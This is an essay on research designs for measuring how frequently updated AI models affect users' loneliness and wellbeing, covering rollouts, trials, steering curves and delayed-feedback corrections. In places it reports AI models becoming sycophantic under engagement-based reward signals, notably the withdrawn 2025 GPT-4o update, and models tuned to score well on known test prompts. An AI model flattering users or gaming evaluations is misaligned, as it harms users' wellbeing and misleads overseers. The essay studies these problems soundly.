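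In a staggered rollout, the comparison lasts only until the last group gets the new version. Suppose a version will eventually lower wellbeing by 0.20 SD, and half of that effect appears within ten weeks. If a quarter of users switch each week, the first group has had the version for three weeks when the last group gets it. The effect is then about 0.04 SD, which takes roughly 11,000 people per group to detect. If the last group instead got the version twelve weeks after the first, the effect would be 0.11 SD and about 1,200 people per group would be enough. When OpenAI spreads a release over a few days, researchers can detect changes in mood but hardly any slower effects.

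Analysts also have to compare each group with people who haven't switched yet. If the version lowers wellbeing by 0.02 SD for every week of use, a group that gets it in week five will then decline at the same rate as a group that got it in week one. Comparing the two groups' declines from week five on would make the version appear to have no effect.

A small study illustrates why the switching dates should be random for each person. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for about a month with "Day", a companion they had built. Day pursued topics in depth until 22 July, jumped between topics for the next month, and returned to pursuing them in depth after 22 August. Which strategies participants met depended only on when they chatted, and 18 of the 22 met both.

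The team wanted to know how people perceive control in a conversation, and the switch gave them something to discuss in interviews. They were not trying to compare the strategies, and the timing would have made a comparison very difficult. The four people who met only the persistent Day chatted over 7 to 13 days. The eight who met the persistent Day, then the restless one, then the persistent one again chatted over 29 to 52 days. (The 29 must be an error, since the middle phase alone lasted 31 days.) Any difference between these groups could come from the strategies or from the length of use. To compare the strategies, Yun and colleagues could have switched each person after one, two or three weeks of use, chosen at random.

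### Randomising again at every release

A developer can also repeat the random assignment at every release, moving half the users to the newest version and leaving the other half on the one they have. After three releases, there are eight possible upgrade histories. Half the users have the newest version, a quarter have the one before it, and an eighth have each of the two oldest.

At each release, the people who move and the people who stay have the same mix of histories on average, so the difference between their outcomes estimates the effect of that release. The same 3,200 people can take part every time, with 1,600 in each group, whereas separate experiments would need new participants for each release. Researchers can also see whether a version affects people differently depending on what they used before, which matters if habits or stored memories carry over.

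But with a release every 32 days, two more versions arrive within twelve weeks. By then, only about 400 of the 1,600 people who moved, and about 400 of the 1,600 who stayed behind, would still be on the same version. That is enough people to detect a difference of 0.20 SD after twelve weeks on a single version, but not one of 0.10 SD.

Companies sometimes take this further and reassign users every day. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) compares this with keeping each person in one group and adjusting for a week of earlier data. In the paper's example, daily reassignment gives more precise estimates once a test lasts more than 11 days. But daily reassignment cannot detect learning effects, because the groups no longer differ in past exposure, so it would be useless for measuring loneliness that builds up over months. It could also make the assistant's personality change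 from day to day, which would be an odd product to study.

### Giving both groups the same assistant afterwards

Wellbeing researchers often want to measure how months of use have affected a person, separately from how the current version makes them feel. Google faced a similar problem with advertising. People who see many poor adverts may learn to ignore adverts, and people who see good ones may start paying more attention. While two groups see different adverts, their clicks reflect both the adverts on screen and what they have learned from earlier ones.

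Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why simply running the test for longer was not enough. The learned effect was small, and seasonal changes or other updates to Google's systems could shift the direct effect by more than that. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for these shifts with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment instead:

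1. In a pre-period, both groups get the same system, to check that they behave alike.
2. In the treatment period, one group gets system A and the other gets system B, usually for about three months.
3. In the post-period, both groups get the same system again.

In the last step, season and new updates affect both groups in the same way, so if the random assignment worked, any difference between the groups must come from what they experienced before.

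The post-period gives no results until the treatment is over. To follow the learning as it happened, Google added people who normally got system A but were randomly chosen to get B for one day. On that day they saw the same system as the long-term B group, so differences in behaviour between the two groups came from what they had used before. Google tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly, and one learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well.

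*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes these changes to the quality of the adverts that people had previously seen or clicked. Google used the findings to cut the number of adverts in mobile search by about half over two years. The paper reports that this was good for both users and the business, although short tests might have favoured showing more adverts.

*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a method from Microsoft that needs no post-period. It compares the gap between two groups early in an ordinary test with the gap later on, and attributes the change to learning. This assumes that nothing else alters the gap, such as a seasonal effect that differs between the groups or an update to one of the versions. The method is a poor fit for assistants because they are updated so often.

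To see how the post-period would work for an assistant, suppose one random group uses a warm version for twelve weeks and another uses a reserved version. The warm version makes people feel 0.10 SD less lonely for as long as they have it. Meanwhile they see less of their friends, which by week twelve has made them 0.20 SD lonelier. Both groups then move to the same new version, and the effect of lost contact halves every four weeks. In the table, positive numbers mean that the warm group is lonelier:

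| Time of measurement | Effect of the current version | Effect of past use | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of week 12 | −0.10 SD | +0.20 SD | +0.10 SD |
| Just after the move | 0 | +0.20 SD | +0.20 SD |
| 4 weeks after the move | 0 | +0.10 SD | +0.10 SD |
| 8 weeks after the move | 0 | +0.05 SD | +0.05 SD |

The gap between the groups doubles when the warm version disappears. Both groups are then using the new version, so the difference between them must come from the previous twelve weeks. Someone who had followed only the warm group would probably blame the new version.

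If people filled in a questionnaire about the past two weeks on the day they moved to the new version, their answers would still describe the old versions. Two weeks later, their answers would describe the new one, but the difference between groups would have shrunk to about 0.14 SD, which takes about 800 people per group to detect. After eight weeks, detecting it would take more than 6,000 per group.

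Google's procedure needs a few changes to work for assistants. The version that both groups switch to should be new to both. If everyone switched to the reserved version, only the warm group would experience a change, and the effect of switching would look like damage from past use of the warm version. Even if the version is new to everyone, people may miss a warm model more than a reserved one. Recording how much time participants spend with friends would help distinguish grief over the old model from a loss of contact with friends.

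Even after both groups move to the common version, the assistant may treat them differently because of memories it stored earlier. To test for this, researchers could clear the assistant's memory for a random half of each group. If the groups differed only among participants whose stored memories were kept, those memories would explain the difference. If they differed just as much among participants whose stored memories were cleared, the participants themselves would have changed. Losing the memories might upset participants, but it would happen in both groups.

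Researchers should also keep surveying people who stop using the assistant. If the warm version drove away its unhappiest users, surveying only those who remained would make its effect on wellbeing look better than it was. Google's one-day comparison would not work well for assistants, because users would notice a one-day change of personality far more than a different set of adverts.

The post-period otherwise suits products that change often, because the old versions don't have to stay available during it. Developers eventually move everyone to a common version. If a holdback ends because its old model is retired, researchers can turn it into a post-period study by continuing the questionnaires. Outside researchers could also run a post-period study with three snapshots. Three months of recruitment, twelve weeks of use and eight weeks of follow-up come to about 33 weeks, well within the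 year for which Anthropic commits to keeping its newest models.

### Adding and dropping versions as results arrive

All the designs so far have a planned end. In 2013, Mohr and colleagues proposed one without a planned end, for apps and websites that support health and behaviour change. *Continuous evaluation of evolving behavioral intervention technologies*, usually shortened to CEEBIT, argues that conventional trials can take years and that such products change too quickly to wait for them. *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions* (Anis, Benzies and colleagues, 2025) says that taking a treatment through every phase of testing takes twelve to eighteen years.

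CEEBIT runs several versions of a product at once and routinely collects their users' outcomes. As data accumulate, it drops versions whose outcomes are clearly poorer. New versions can enter at any time. The product should improve over the years without anyone having to freeze it.

How well this works depends on how soon the outcome arrives. Suppose 100 people a week start each version of an assistant, and one version is worse than another by 0.20 SD. The system needs results from about 400 people on each:

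| Outcome measured after | True difference | Earliest decision | Further releases by then, at one every 32 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.20 SD | Week 6 | 1 |
| 12 weeks | 0.20 SD | Week 16 | 3 |
| 12 weeks | 0.10 SD | Week 28 | 6 |

If an outcome takes twelve weeks to appear, 1,600 people will have started the worse version before the system can drop it, and the developer will probably have replaced that version already. CEEBIT is much more promising for outcomes that appear within a couple of weeks.

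Checking the results repeatedly also raises the risk of false alarms. If two versions are equally good, a single test at the usual 5% level will show a false difference 5% of the time. With ten tests spaced evenly as the data accumulate, the chance that at least one shows a false difference is about 19%. Analysts can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, but this makes every decision slower.

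Dropping bad versions early also limits what researchers can learn. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms end obviously bad experiments quickly and so know more about the long-term effects of good changes than of bad ones. An AI developer could avoid this by continuing to survey people after withdrawing the version they used. Anis and colleagues reviewed many of the faster alternatives to conventional trials for use in child health. They preferred another framework and considered the rest not yet well developed.

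A similar but more established method in medicine, the platform trial, tests several treatments against one shared control group. Treatments can join or leave while the trial continues. RECOVERY, a British trial that began in 2020, tested COVID-19 treatments this way. Each new version of an assistant could likewise be added as another group. Because the versions would share a control group, testing five of them with 1,600 people per group would take 9,600 participants, compared with 16,000 for five separate trials.

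Comparing a new arm with controls who joined long before it can bias the result. Suppose a trial recruits 1,000 controls in summer and another 1,000 in winter, when people are 0.10 SD lonelier. In winter it also assigns 1,000 users to a new version that has no effect on loneliness. These users are 0.10 SD lonelier than the summer controls and no different from the winter ones. Compared with all 2,000 controls, the version appears to increase loneliness by 0.05 SD.

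The safest correction is to use only the controls who joined while the new version was available. This removes the bias but widens the margin of error by about 15% in this example. Analysts can recover some of that precision if another arm recruited in both seasons. If its users were also 0.10 SD lonelier in winter, analysts can subtract 0.10 from every winter score and use all the controls. This assumes that winter affects every arm equally, which might be false if a warm assistant is especially comforting in December.

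The control also has to stay the same. In a medical trial the control is often usual care, which can improve, as it did when RECOVERY found that dexamethasone saved lives. A trial that used "whatever ChatGPT offers by default" as its control would have a new control about once a month. An open-weight model would be better because researchers can run the same copy for years, although participants may find it increasingly dated compared with their friends' assistants. A control group with no AI would avoid this problem, but Zhao and colleagues blocked AI for only two weeks, and far fewer people might agree to go without it for a year.

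The best design depends on what the researchers or the developer want to know:

| Question | Design | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What does one exact version do over several months? | Frozen snapshot or open-weight model | The version may be obsolete before publication |
| What have several months of updates done in total? | One long holdback | The effects of individual updates stay mixed together |
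| What did one particular update do? | Two holdback groups, one on each side of the update | The developer has to run several old versions at once |
| How do people react to the switch itself? | Staggered rollout with random dates | The comparison ends when the last group switches |
| Does a version's effect depend on what people used before? | New random assignment at each release | Few people keep one version for long |
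| What has past use done to people? | Post-period on a common version | Results come late, and the effects may be fading |
| Which of several current versions should stay? | CEEBIT | Slow outcomes arrive after the versions have changed |
| How do successive versions compare with one benchmark? | Platform trial with a fixed control | Controls from another period can mislead |

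## Can findings about a retired model be applied to its successors?

By the time researchers publish a trial of one fixed version of an assistant, most people will be using another. Applying the results to the newer version (statisticians call this transport) requires an assumption about what the two versions have in common. The most promising approach is to base that assumption on a behaviour that researchers can measure in both, although the best evidence for this approach comes from trials on a single model.

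### Why findings expire

In *Knowledge Decays*, the political scientist Munger (2019) asks whether a finding from one time will hold later, and calls this temporal validity. The usual way to apply a result to a new setting is to estimate the effect for each kind of person, then average those effects, weighted by each group's share of the new population. Suppose a chatbot reduces loneliness by 0.20 SD in people who live alone and has no effect on anyone else. If 30% of the new users live alone, the predicted average reduction is 0.06 SD.

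Reweighting a study's results to fit a new setting works only if the study included every kind of person and circumstance found in that setting. Munger argues that future settings never meet this condition. For example, studies of government censorship from before the mid-2000s included no protesters with smartphones, which later changed what censors could hide. Reweighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from the study entirely. Similarly, a trial from before ChatGPT had memory includes nobody whose assistant could draw on a year of conversations.

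Online platforms can change substantially during a single research project. Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* discusses experiments that Meta and seventeen outside academics ran around the 2020 US election. In one, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. By the time the results came out in 2023, Instagram had moved to a much more algorithmic feed, so Munger calls the study "already historical".

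Language models have shortened the timescale further. Munger writes in *AI as Normal Science* that very little of the early research on what ChatGPT could or couldn't do was still relevant six months later. The journal Munger co-edits now considers tests of language models only if they compare several models, places or times.

Rubin's *Contained Experiments, Reproducibility Crisis?, Six Types of Metascience, and Personal Predictions* summarises Munger's newer idea of comparing the speed of an experiment with the speed at which its subject changes. A twelve-week trial lasts 2.6 times as long as the average interval between documented changes to free ChatGPT. That ratio probably overstates how fast findings about wellbeing go out of date, since many updates don't change the relevant behaviour.

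*Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Munger's, describing research on AI models no longer in use as "generally of historical rather than practical interest". Yet it also reports that mental health apps reduced depression and anxiety by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 SD across 176 trials, and that AI chatbots reduced them by an average of 0.28 to 0.31 SD across 39 trials. These similar averages suggest that not everything changes with the technology, but they don't show that one chatbot's effect predicts its successor's, because individual products can differ widely even when the average stays the same.

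The delay also affects regulation. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, argue that research moves too slowly to hold technology companies to account. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, companies leave safety research to independent scientists who lack money and data, so good evidence arrives late, governments struggle to regulate, and companies have even less reason to pay for research. Orben and Matias want researchers to start testing remedies while still gathering evidence of harm.

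A developer can respond to almost any finding of harm by pointing out that it has since replaced the model. Sometimes this is a fair response, but nobody can judge when it is without a way to tell which findings also apply to the successor.

In *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) consider Munger too pessimistic. They summarise Munger's argument in three steps: applying a finding elsewhere requires knowledge of the new setting, the new setting is in the future, and nobody can know the future. They reply that every causal estimate needs assumptions, even one from a randomised trial, where analysts usually assume that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another participant. People expect a light switch to work tomorrow because they understand how it works, and researchers can likewise look for mechanisms that persist.

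Researchers also have an advantage when they study assistants rather than societies. When they apply an old finding to a new model, that model already exists, so they can test its behaviour on the day of release. They still don't know how months of that behaviour will affect people, so they need a link between behaviour and outcomes that holds across versions.

### Testing a principle on several versions

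In *Trials of Intervention Principles*, Mohr and colleagues propose testing a principle instead of a single version of a product. Before the trial, researchers write a principle statement that names the strategy for changing behaviour, any features essential to it, and the outcome it should improve. Everything in the statement stays fixed, while other parts of the product may change.

Their example is the app MyFitnessPal, whose principle could be that people lose weight and exercise more when they set goals, record their meals and exercise, and see the results in charts. Adding a barcode scanner would be acceptable because it only makes recording easier. Adding a social network probably wouldn't be, because users might then lose weight to avoid embarrassment in front of their friends.

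For an assistant, suppose researchers want to know whether encouraging people to discuss problems with friends reduces loneliness:

| Part of the design | In this trial | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reduce loneliness | No |
| Strategy | Encourage users to talk to friends about their problems | No |
| Feature | A suggestion during personal conversations | No, because the statement names it |
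| Form | Wording of the suggestion, and the model that writes it | Yes, if the model still makes the suggestion |
| Timing | Near the end of a conversation | Yes, unless the statement specifies it |

The method also covers how to decide on a change. Researchers state in advance how much they expect people to use each feature, so they can recognise a problem when use falls short. Before making a change, they ask whether it would alter the principle, how they will know whether it worked, and whether it would provide another explanation for the trial's results. They compare the proposed version with the first one as well as the latest, because several small changes can add up to a different treatment. They also record each change and the reason for it.

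Researchers can sometimes protect the comparison by changing the control group's product too. For example, if they add motivational messages to the app they are testing, they can add similar messages to the control app. They can also decide on changes without seeing the control group's results, which makes it harder to steer the trial towards the answer they want.

A simple analysis pools all the versions, which gives one average effect and hides the differences between them. Mohr and colleagues suggest running a sequence of small trials instead, each comparing the current version with a control. In their illustrative model, the effect of a version is:

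effect = β × version factor × usage factor

Here β is the effect of the best possible version with full use, and both factors lie between 0 and 1. If β is 0.20 SD, the version factor is 0.6 and the usage factor is 0.8, the effect is about 0.10 SD.

This equation would need changes before anyone used it for assistants. Because the version factor can't be negative, one version can weaken the benefit of another but never turn it into harm. The formula for the usage factor also gives 0.5 for someone who never opens the product, so the equation would predict half the benefit for a non-user. Mohr and colleagues say their model would need refining.

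Results from several versions can show how far to trust a prediction about the next. Suppose four versions of the friend-encouraging assistant reduce loneliness by 0.08, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.16 SD. The average reduction is 0.12 SD, and a 95% prediction interval for the result of a similar trial on the next version runs from −0.01 to 0.25. With ten versions and the same average and spread, the interval would narrow to between 0.03 and 0.21. Both intervals rest on the assumption, which Munger doubts, that the next version will resemble the earlier ones as much as they resemble each other.

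Munger does describe one success with this kind of prediction. A study of family size used census data from 166 combinations of country and year. Once it drew on more than 50 of these combinations, it could generally predict the effect in other countries and years without bias. At one version every 32 days, 50 versions of ChatGPT would take over four years to appear.

Mohr and colleagues wrote for researchers who control their own product, and they expected most changes to be minor and infrequent. Researchers studying ordinary ChatGPT don't control it, and its changes are not mostly minor and infrequent. Mohr and colleagues' method better suits a team with its own chat page, which can keep its instructions and replace the underlying model. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues made GPT-4o sycophantic through instructions and processing around the model, and another team could try the same with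 newer models. But the same instructions might produce much less flattery in a model trained to avoid it, so the team would also have to measure the flattery.

### Placing a new version on a dose-response curve

The four-week UK trial by Kirk and colleagues provides a way to link a measured behaviour to its effects. They treated relationship-seeking as a dose, which they could raise or lower in small steps:

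1. They wrote a rubric describing relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies.
2. Three language models wrote example conversations with both a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply. Another model graded the examples, and the team kept the 89% with high scores. Branching the longer conversations at each reply gave 16,141 pairs.
3. They used these pairs to train the steering vector. As Llama reads a conversation, each of its layers represents the text as lists of numbers. Training searched for a list, *v*, that made the relationship-seeking reply more likely when added to one layer's numbers, and the relationship-avoiding reply more likely when subtracted.
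4. They compared vectors for different layers of two sizes of Llama. They chose one for layer 31 of the larger model because it changed the behaviour strongly with little loss of coherence.
5. They multiplied the vector by a strength, λ, so that the layer's numbers *h* became *h* + λ*v*. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is strongly relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold and formal.
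6. They checked the result with 297 people, whose ratings of relationship-seeking rose in a straight line with λ while their ratings of coherence held steady.

Written instructions can also make a model warmer, but with less control. Raising λ by one unit increased relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, while the equivalent change in instructions increased it by 1.83 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 with GPT-4o. When simulated users asked the model to change its style partway through a conversation, the steered model's scores moved by less than 0.25 points, while the instructed models' scores fell by about four. Participants in a month-long trial could easily have changed an instructed model's assigned level of relationship-seeking just by asking.

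In the main trial, about 400 people used the model at each of five strengths (λ), which were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers fitted each outcome to the curve *a* + *b*₁λ + *b*₂λ² + *b*₃λ³, with further terms for time and the other assigned conditions. The squared and cubed terms allow an outcome to rise and then fall as strength increases. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were all highest at a strength of 0.5 and lower at 1, the warmest setting.

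To compare other models with this scale, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 rated one reply per prompt for relationship-seeking, on a scale of 1 to 10, and rated the steered Llama's replies at all five strengths in the same way. The 100 models' scores rose by 0.95 points with each year of release (confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median model from 2025 matched the steered Llama at a strength of 0.28 (0.22 to 0.39).

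If one unit of strength corresponds to 2.39 points, the trend of 0.95 points a year amounts to about 0.4 units a year. The median model would then reach nearly 0.7 in 2026, beyond the strength at which attachment was highest. This extrapolation is rough, because the two figures come from different prompts and graders, and ChatGPT's tone has since changed in both directions. But it shows that a rise in warmth could have increased attachment in 2025 and might reduce it later.

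A new version could be placed on the curve within a day of its release. Researchers would give it the same prompts, score its replies in the same way, find the strength of steering with the same score, and read off the outcome. The following numbers are invented:

| Steering strength | Relationship-seeking score | Sadness when conversations end (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 44 |
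| 1 | 7.4 | 42 |

If the current version scores 5.6, halfway between the first two rows, the predicted sadness is 42. For a successor that scores 6.8, halfway between the last two, the predicted sadness is 43. The successor is noticeably warmer, but the prediction rises by only one point because the two versions are on opposite sides of the peak.

Such a prediction works only if the score means the same thing for both versions. OpenAI could retire GPT-4.1, the commercial model that did the scoring. Researchers can deal with this by keeping all the old replies and having any new grader score them alongside the new ones. Another problem, which Jang and colleagues point out, is that companies adapt their models to do well on public tests. A developer could train a model to give reserved answers to 100 known prompts without changing how it talks to a lonely user, so some prompts should stay secret.

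A score based on single replies may also miss how a model behaves over time. The people in the trial had about twenty conversations, and a model that starts out formal could become affectionate by the tenth.

The curve applies to a successor only if its other traits change along with warmth as they did in the trial. When Kirk and colleagues raised the strength from −1.5 to 1.5, Llama's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%, so the curve shows the combined effect of more warmth and more sycophancy. OpenAI's update of October 2026 reduced flattery, so a version could now be as warm as one in the trial but much less flattering. If flattery caused most of the attachment, the curve would overstate that version's effect. A trial that varied the two traits separately could show whether it did.

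New features may also change the effect of warmth. Participants used written chat, and a warm voice may affect people more than warm text. The evidence on memory is somewhat reassuring. Half the participants had a chatbot that could draw on summaries of earlier conversations. They clearly noticed this, but it made little difference to most outcomes. But four weeks of summaries is much less than the years of history that ChatGPT can now use.

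The users have to be similar as well. Researchers could adjust the results for a younger or lonelier population, but the trial included nobody under 18, so using the curve to predict effects on teenagers requires a further assumption. People may also react differently to a warm assistant once they have had one for years.

Kirk and colleagues measured human outcomes with only one base model, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The next step is to randomly assign people to two newer models with different scores and compare the difference in outcomes with the curve's prediction. If the prediction fails, repeating the trial with a steering vector for a newer open-weight model would help show whether the base model is the reason.

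### Reweighting old conversations

Developers have records of a great many conversations with older models, which they could in principle use to estimate a new model's effects before anyone has used it. The method, called importance sampling, gives more weight to conversations that the new model would have been more likely to produce than the old one.

For each logged reply, the developer divides its probability under the new model by its probability under the old one. Multiplying these ratios gives the weight for that user's whole history:

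weight = (new probability of reply 1 ÷ old probability of reply 1) × (the same for reply 2) × …

The weighted average of the users' outcomes then estimates what would have happened with the new model. The probabilities of the users' own messages cancel out of the weights, assuming people would respond to the same words in the same way whichever model wrote them. The old model must also have had some chance of producing every reply the new one might give. This is the condition Munger describes, applied to replies instead of people, and it rules out learning about a new voice mode from written chats.

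Even when these assumptions hold, the weights become useless over long histories. Suppose a model can give only two kinds of reply, warm and plain. The old model gave a warm reply half the time, and the new one will do so 60% of the time. Each warm reply then has a ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and each plain one has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the average squared weight is 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04 for one reply and 1.04ⁿ for *n* replies. Dividing the number of users by this figure gives the effective sample size, which is roughly how many users with equal weights would be as informative:

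| Replies per user | Effective sample size from 10,000 users |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6,756 |
| 50 | 1,407 |
| 100 | 198 |
| 200 | 4 |

Someone who gets five replies a day for twelve weeks gets 420 replies. If half of them are warm, this person's weight is 1.2²¹⁰ × 0.8²¹⁰, or about 0.0002. A user who got 60% warm replies would have a weight of about 4,700, but only around one user in 40,000 would get that many. A sample of 10,000 would probably include no such person, and if it did, the estimate would depend almost entirely on how that person felt. To get an estimate as precise as one from 400 people who had used the new model, the developer would need records from about 5.7 billion users of the old one.

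The problem is worse with real models because a reply consists of many pieces of text, each with its own ratio, so the weights can become unusable within a single long answer. Developers can cap the largest weights, but the estimate then moves back towards the old model's results. They can also reweight only the last reply before a rating, which may work for estimating whether people liked an answer. To estimate loneliness after three months, they would have to reduce each conversation to a few traits, such as how warm or flattering the model was, and then make much the same assumptions as with the dose-response curve.

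### Preserving retired models

If a developer keeps a retired model, researchers can test it in new ways once the outcomes are known. Suppose a survey in March 2027 finds that people who mainly used one version in autumn 2026 have become lonelier, and researchers suspect that the version discouraged users from meeting friends, which nobody had measured at the time. The developer can test that version and its successors on the same new prompts. If the successors behave in the same way, the finding is more likely to apply to them. If they don't, the suspected cause may already be gone.

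Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. When Anthropic retires a model, it will interview the model and preserve a report on its development and use. The company says it still has to retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them rise roughly in proportion to their number.

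Outside researchers still lose access when a model retires. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again but gives no date. In the meantime, some researchers may be able to keep using a model through Amazon Bedrock or Google's service for Claude models, which set their own retirement dates.

Weights alone are not enough to recreate what people used. The developer would also need the instructions, settings, routing rules and memory system from the time, and outsiders can't check these unless the developer has kept and shared them.

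Researchers can't rerun the months that people spent with a retired version, even if they restore it perfectly. They could feed a user's old messages to another model, but after the first different reply the user might have written something else. A new trial of the restored version would give valid evidence about its effects on today's participants, but they would bring habits and expectations from newer assistants, so the result could differ from what happened in 2026.

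Researchers who expect to lose access to a model can save a large set of its replies before the retirement date, and Anthropic's 60 days' notice is long enough to do this. The set should cover many kinds of behaviour, including long conversations, because nobody can put new questions to the model once it is gone. Munger makes a similar point about the Pew Research Center, which began asking Americans about their social media use before social media's importance to politics was obvious. Scholars who became interested later could not have gone back to collect those answers.

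## What happens when developers learn from outcomes that arrive several releases late?

Developers also use findings about old versions to decide how the next one should behave. They get ratings of single answers within seconds, but measurements of loneliness after twelve weeks of use arrive about three releases later. If developers rely on the late measurements, they may keep correcting an error that is already fixed. Relying on the early ratings can produce an assistant that people like even though it is bad for them.

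### Two updates that OpenAI withdrew within a week

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on fast feedback from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

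Before the release, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users, and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with other users' suggested that they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval, and it decided to release the update.

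OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT every day could have had the old version, the update, the update with new instructions and then the old version again within six days.

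Automated monitoring was enough to make OpenAI roll back its June 2025 update to o4-mini, which was meant to improve the length of answers.

Both faults showed up in individual conversations, so OpenAI could act without knowing how users would feel in July. A milder form of sycophancy might have stayed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt understood by a sycophantic AI but were less satisfied with their real-world interactions, and thumbs-up ratings would capture only the first effect.

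OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily but did not say how long "long-term" was. Satisfaction may also be the wrong measure, since people can be satisfied with an assistant that slowly replaces their friends.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), a position paper, argues that this problem affects training in general. Wellbeing outcomes are delayed and hard to observe at scale, so developers train models on measures with plentiful data instead, such as engagement and helpfulness. The models then get very good at increasing those measures.

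The same thing can happen with outcomes that are much easier to measure. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes early attempts to train an open-weight model to run small businesses in a benchmark. Rewarding the model for good daily decisions about restocking single items raised its daily scores but lowered its profit over 90 days. Each order looked sensible on its own, but orders had minimum fees, stock aged, and every purchase drew on the same cash.

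### Correcting an error three releases later

Suppose a developer ignores the fast signals and relies only on wellbeing outcomes. Let *x*(*n*) be the error of version *n* on some behavioural trait, such as warmth. A positive error means the version is too warm for its users' long-term good, and a negative one means it is too cold. At each release, the developer corrects a fixed share, *g*, of the latest error it has learned about:

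*x*(*n* + 1) = *x*(*n*) − *g* × *x*(*n* − *k*)

Here *k* is the delay, counted in releases. If a new version comes out every 4 weeks and outcomes take 12 weeks to appear, *k* = 3. The outcomes of version 0 arrive as version 3 comes out, and the developer uses them to design version 4.

Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, studied equations of this kind for a journal of population biology. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits them and a later author, Kuruklis, with the exact condition for the error to die out:

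0 < *g* < 2 cos(*kπ* / (2*k* + 1))

For *k* = 3, the limit is about 0.445. Above it, each swing is larger than the one before. Below it, the error shrinks in the end but may first overshoot, so that a version that was too warm gives way to one that is too cold. To avoid overshooting, the developer has to correct much more gently. Berezansky and Braverman (2009), in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*, give the condition, which they take from a book by Györi and Ladas:

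*g* ≤ *kᵏ* / (*k* + 1)ᵏ⁺¹

For *k* = 3 this is 27/256, or about 0.105.

The table follows ten releases for three values of *g*, starting from an assistant that has been 10 points too warm for some time:

| Release | *g* = 0.1 | *g* = 0.2 | *g* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 4.0 | −8.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | −14.0 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 0.4 | −16.4 |
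| 6 | 4.3 | −0.8 | −15.2 |
| 7 | 3.6 | −1.6 | −10.4 |
| 8 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 9 | 2.5 | −2.1 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 | −1.9 | 17.0 |

With *g* = 0.6, the first correction removes 6 of the 10 points. The next three sets of outcomes also come from versions that were 10 points too warm, so the developer takes off another 6 points each time. By the time the developer sees the effect of the first correction, the assistant is 14 points too cold. The developer then overcorrects in the other direction, and by release 12 the assistant is 24 points too warm.

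With *g* = 0.2, the assistant becomes about 2 points too cold and then slowly recovers. With *g* = 0.1, it never overshoots, but a fifth of the original error remains after 40 weeks.

Longer delays call for gentler corrections. These limits assume a release every four weeks:

| Outcomes arrive after | *k* | Error dies out if *g* is below | No overshoot if *g* is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
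| 12 weeks | 3 | 0.445 | 0.105 |
| 24 weeks | 6 | 0.241 | 0.057 |
| 52 weeks | 13 | 0.116 | 0.027 |

A developer who waits a year for outcomes and wants to avoid overshoot would still have about 6.5 of the 10 points left to correct after a year of corrections. Releasing more often doesn't help much. With a release every two weeks and outcomes after twelve weeks, *k* rises to 6 and the limit on *g* falls by nearly half, so the developer makes twice as many corrections of about half the size.

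The swings in ChatGPT's tone between August 2025 and February 2026 came too quickly to be caused by delayed outcome data, although they resemble the pattern in the *g* = 0.6 column. OpenAI made two of the changes within three weeks of releasing the version it was correcting, so it can't have been reacting to twelve-week outcomes.

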